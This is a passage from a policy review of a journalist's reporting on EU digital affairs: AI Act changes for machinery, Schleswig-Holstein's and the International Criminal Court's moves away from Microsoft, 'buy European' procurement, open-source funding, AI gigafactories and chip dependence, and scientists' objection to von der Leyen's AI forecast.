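Other products stay under the AI Act, with some relief. The Commission can limit how far the Act applies where a product law already has similar AI requirements, and has until August 2027 to decide where to do so. This is close to the product-by-product approach that the double-regulation argument supports. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI function that only assists the user or improves performance no longer automatically triggers the high-risk duties if its failure would not endanger anyone.

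The consumer organisation BEUC thought the deal gave away too much. It warned that faulty machines no longer under AI supervision could hurt people, Köver and Glismann reported. It also saw a back door to deregulation in a clause that apparently lets the Commission take more AI systems out of the Act without a new law. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, welcomed the end of duplicate checks for machinery but wanted the same for medical devices and radio equipment. Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal who led the talks for Parliament's civil liberties committee, called the result "a limited change on machinery products, with clear safeguards".

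The European Parliament approved the deal in June with less enthusiasm than in March, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions.

The German government had hoped for more but would approve the compromise, government sources told Table.Media on 13 May. Measured against Merz's speech in Hanover, it had won one law out of twelve. But it may have won nearly everything Richter had asked for in Cyprus, if by "industrial regulation" he meant the law on machinery.

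## Europe's dependence on foreign software, chips and computing power

In his first months at Euractiv, Henning covered a German state and an international court that had decided, for different reasons, to stop using Microsoft Office. The state was much further along in the switch.

### Schleswig-Holstein leaves Microsoft Office

On 15 September 2025 Henning recommended his latest article to anyone tired of "years-long debates" about whether European administrations depend too much on American software. The article described a German state that was already replacing Microsoft Office. His description fits Euractiv's *The German state pioneering digital sovereignty*, which a discussion forum reproduced in part without a byline. The state is Schleswig-Holstein, in the far north, with about 3 million inhabitants and 30,000 civil servants, roughly as many people as work for the European Commission.

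The table combines Euractiv's account with figures from slides published by DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce.

| Microsoft product | Replacement | Progress in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Word and PowerPoint | LibreOffice | Office licences due to fall by more than two-thirds by the end of September |
| Exchange and Outlook (email) | Open-Xchange and Thunderbird | 41,500 mailboxes moved |
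| SharePoint (shared documents) | Nextcloud | More than 12,000 users |
| Windows | Linux | Pilot with about 150 people |

The move to LibreOffice has since reached 80%, and the state planned a one-off investment of €9 million for 2026. Dirk Schrödter, the state's digital minister, told Euractiv he wanted to get rid of all but a very few Office licences by 2029.

His reasons go beyond the price of licences. In its introduction to him, *#rp26 speaker Dirk Schrödter*, the conference organiser re:publica argues that dependence on large software monopolies slows innovation, endangers data protection and leaves the state open to blackmail.

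Schrödter said the switch was "supposed to change as little as possible" for staff, but an association of judges called for a return to Outlook because of outages in the new email programs. According to the DIHK slides, there were some 2,000 incidents during the email move, about one for every 20 mailboxes, though these could range from forgotten passwords to the outages the judges described. Staff spent more than 16,000 hours helping colleagues adapt between January and August 2025. According to the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Plenarprotokoll 20/96* (2025), members of the state parliament agreed on 24 September to treat as urgent a motion from the liberal FDP, which held the state government responsible for the switch in the motion's title.

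The case is good evidence that a large administration can replace its office software while continuing to operate, but weaker evidence that the change will last. Munich moved its city administration to Linux in the 2000s, then decided in 2017 to go back to Windows.

Schleswig-Holstein still needs some Office licences to exchange documents with other regions and the federal tax administration. A state that switches alone has to stay compatible with everyone who hasn't, so switching would probably be easier if several governments did it together.

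### The International Criminal Court and openDesk

On 30 October 2025, Henning reported that the International Criminal Court in The Hague had confirmed it would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported this first, according to Digital Watch's *ICC to replace Microsoft Office with European open-source platform*. openDesk combines at least nine open-source products, according to The Stack. ZenDiS, a company the German state founded in 2022 and fully owns, maintains it.

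The International Criminal Court had a more pressing reason than Schleswig-Holstein to drop Microsoft. The US government had imposed sanctions on court staff, including the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. According to Handelsblatt, as summarised in heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*, Microsoft blocked Khan's email and the court feared further reprisals from Donald Trump. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft could have blocked Khan's mailbox without suspending service to the rest of the court.

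When Henning reported the International Criminal Court's decision to replace Microsoft Office, the contracts were "about to be signed", according to Brussels Signal's *International Criminal Court ditches Microsoft Office ‘to remain autonomous’* (2025). Particle.news' *International Criminal Court to Replace Microsoft Office With European Open-Source Suite OpenDesk* adds that the court gave no timetable.

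Few public bodies face the court's problem. The US government has no obvious reason to sanction a town hall in Bavaria, so the case is little help in judging how urgently most administrations should switch. But it does show that a government can affect a foreign institution through its software supplier. openDesk carries some of the same risk, because another government owns the company behind it. However, its open-source licence would let the court keep using the software and hire somebody else to run it.

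### EuroStack and "buy European"

Before these cases, Henning covered plans to reduce Europe's overall dependence on foreign technology. In February 2025 he wrote about EuroStack, a proposal for European alternatives at every layer of digital technology, from chips and data centres to software. He wrote that countless earlier initiatives for Europe's digital economy had had little success and that EuroStack was an attempt at a broader approach.

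Supporters of the EuroStack start from Europe's weak economy. *#EuroStack* (Berjon, Caffarra and colleagues, 2025), a pitch for the idea, cites a report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which blamed low productivity growth largely on Europe's failure to make full use of digital technology. In *A bold proposal to build the ‘EuroStack’* (2025), the think tank CEPS argued on security grounds that every country needs its own computing power, digital identity and payment systems, and a reliable supply of chips. Open Future's *EuroStack* (2025) reports that CEPS had supported the main study of the idea, so CEPS was not a neutral judge.

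The obvious objection is the cost, which the study summarised on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *EuroStack* page put at around €300 billion over about ten years.

A cheaper way to help European suppliers is to make public authorities buy from them. On 10 March 2025 Henning described an emerging debate in Brussels about whether to force authorities to meet part of their digital needs this way. A week later he reported that the Commission would not say whether it planned such rules for software and cloud services, because its review was at too early a stage.

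heise online's *Industry calls on EU Commission to launch "Buy European" initiative* reports that almost 90 companies and associations asked the Commission for a clear commitment to European products. The signatories included Airbus, the French cloud company OVH and Nextcloud, whose software Schleswig-Holstein now uses. They argue that European suppliers will not grow without customers, and that governments are very large customers. Several of the signatories would also gain from the rule they asked for.

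Critics object that a European preference would break World Trade Organization rules and the Government Procurement Agreement, whose members open many public contracts to one another's companies, and that friendly countries might then retaliate. EuroStack (2026), the campaign for the plan, says the legal objection is really a political one. It points out that the United States has favoured domestic suppliers under the Buy American Act since 1933, and that China obstructs European companies through its bureaucracy. By its account, Europe would otherwise be the only large economy that stops itself from favouring its own companies.

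This answers the charge of protectionism better than it answers the legal objection. The United States waives the Buy American Act for many purchases from countries in the procurement agreement, including EU members. A European rule without similar exceptions would go further than the American one.

European products may also not be good enough. Wildberger, the German digital minister, said in an interview carried by The Sunday Guardian that American companies were still far ahead in areas such as AI and that Germany would need them as partners. *Position on "Buy European"*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, accepts some protection but proposes that Europe first identify its indispensable products and support only those. This seems sensible for procurement, because an administration that lost access to email would stop working within hours, whereas the loss of a design program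 might only inconvenience a few people.

The idea gained support inside the Commission. Executive Vice-President Stéphane Séjourné later initiated a call by around 1,200 business leaders for European public money to support European production, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *DIGITAL SME co-signs urgent call for European preference in public procurement*.

On 25 November 2025, Henning reported that a group of lawmakers wanted the European Parliament itself to use more European software and hardware. They listed many products that they said could replace the Parliament's mostly American ones. Searches found no other account of this call. The experience of judges in Schleswig-Holstein suggests that much work remains even when a replacement is available.

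### Paying for open source

In March 2025 Henning pointed out that people who wanted the EU to support open rivals to American social media had overlooked how long it had been doing so. It had funded Mastodon, the video platform PeerTube and ActivityPub, the technical standard that lets such services exchange posts.

Much of this funding came through Next Generation Internet, a programme that gave promising projects money quickly and with little paperwork. That June, in *The EU Commission’s vague plans for open source*, Henning published an internal paper on what would follow it. The programme was to continue under a new name and focus more on commercial value. The paper also called on the Commission to support open source in public administrations and to consider a new legal form. Henning wrote that the planned changes were "ruffling some feathers", especially because they had been vague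 for months.

Commercial value is a reasonable test for a product meant to compete with Microsoft, but it suits shared components less well, because thousands of programs may rely on code that nobody can sell. The Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, warned that without money for maintenance such components could become insecure or lose their maintainers. Its *OSI welcomes the European Union’s “Tech Sovereignty” package* reports that the Commission's later strategy will expand the programme as the Open Internet Stack, a name already used in the headline of Henning's article, and separately fund the maintenance of essential components.

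On 29 October 2025 Henning reported that the Commission had allowed France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands to build digital infrastructure together. Their project, the Digital Commons EDIC, covers AI, cloud services, cybersecurity and, "curiously", social networks. An EDIC is a legal structure through which governments can run shared digital projects. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package Finally Puts Open Source* includes the Digital Commons EDIC among the bodies meant to support the Commission's open-source strategy. Such a joint project could ease Schleswig-Holstein's compatibility problem if the four governments also used what they built.

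### AI gigafactories and American chips

Web and news searches found no article by Henning on chips or on AI gigafactories, the very large data centres that the EU wants for training and running AI models. Euractiv did cover the subject, and Euronews (2026) cited its report that France was unhappy about European taxpayers' money being spent on mass purchases of American chips. Digital Watch's *France pushes EU AI gigafactories to support European technology* adds that France wanted the gigafactories to test and scale up European technology instead of mainly raising demand for Nvidia's.

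The European Commission opened the call for up to seven AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026, and bids were due by 12 November. Each site is to have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make it about four times as powerful as the data centres now running in the EU, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *EU lays out USD 11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). The Commission argues that the shortage of computing power is a major obstacle to competing in AI.

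The EU's call for AI gigafactories has a headline budget of €30 billion, with €10 billion to come from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. Stan's (2026) *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* reported that only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened. According to Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion*, the first group of up to four projects can each receive at most €100 million from the EU, which member states match. That comes to €800 million for four sites, which is consistent with the €1 billion figure, but the Commission expects a single site to cost at least €4–5 billion.

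Most of the public support will be a promise to buy computing time. The EU and 18 member states will purchase it jointly so that investors know they will have at least one large customer, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The reasoning is the same as in "buy European", except that much of the investors' money will then go to American chipmakers. AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent to supply the projects, according to DW.

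How much this matters depends on which risk Europe is worried about. An American company can cut off an email account remotely, as the court in The Hague feared, but it can't easily take back a chip in a Spanish data centre. The sites would still need American approval to replace chips or expand, and software to assign work to the chips. CEPS (2025) wrote that near-exclusive reliance on Nvidia would be tolerable only if users fully controlled that software.

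Chips for the AI gigafactories could need replacing early. The sites will open in 2028 at the earliest, and Internet Policy Review's *The AI Gigafactory* warns that chips bought for them now might be out of date by then.

Building European chips instead would take far more money. Soares (2026) reports in *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine its Own Chip Strategy* that Europe makes less than 10% of the world's chips and relies on American designers and Asian manufacturers for the most advanced ones. Euronews puts the total investment needed for the planned second Chips Act, the EU's programme for its semiconductor industry, at €200–300 billion. Cytera (2026) argues in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?* that Europe should support computing power and not try to build a "semiconductor fortress". Europe hardly has a choice for the next few years, because a gigafactory would stand empty if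 its operators waited for competitive European chips. France's proposal to test European technology at the sites could still give new chip designers a first customer.

### The scientists' letter to von der Leyen

The case for spending this much on computing power depends partly on how fast AI will improve. In a budget speech in May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen said the EU had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added.

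On 10 November Henning reported that scientists had written to her in protest. The letter had 73 signatories at first, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later. After a lengthy process, the signatories had learned from the Commission that her statement relied on the technology executives Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI. In the letter, which *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they dismissed the executives' claims as marketing driven by profit and ideology. They asked her to retract the statement, check companies' claims carefully and seek impartial evidence.

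Shrishak and Birhane (2025), who supported the letter, complained of "policymaking by speculation" in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*. Their concern about the sources was reasonable, because Huang's company is the most likely supplier of chips for the gigafactories and he gains if the Commission believes that it urgently needs more of them. But executives see unreleased models and test results that outside scientists do not, so a forecast that ignored executives entirely would also leave out relevant information.

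Searches found no public reply from the Commission.

The letter also called the prediction inaccurate, but that criticism now looks wrong. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Von der Leyen never defined "human reasoning", so nobody can say exactly how accurate her forecast was, but it was much closer than the 2050 estimate it replaced. The signatories' request for independent evidence looks more reasonable, because the Commission could not have known in May 2025 whether the executives were right.
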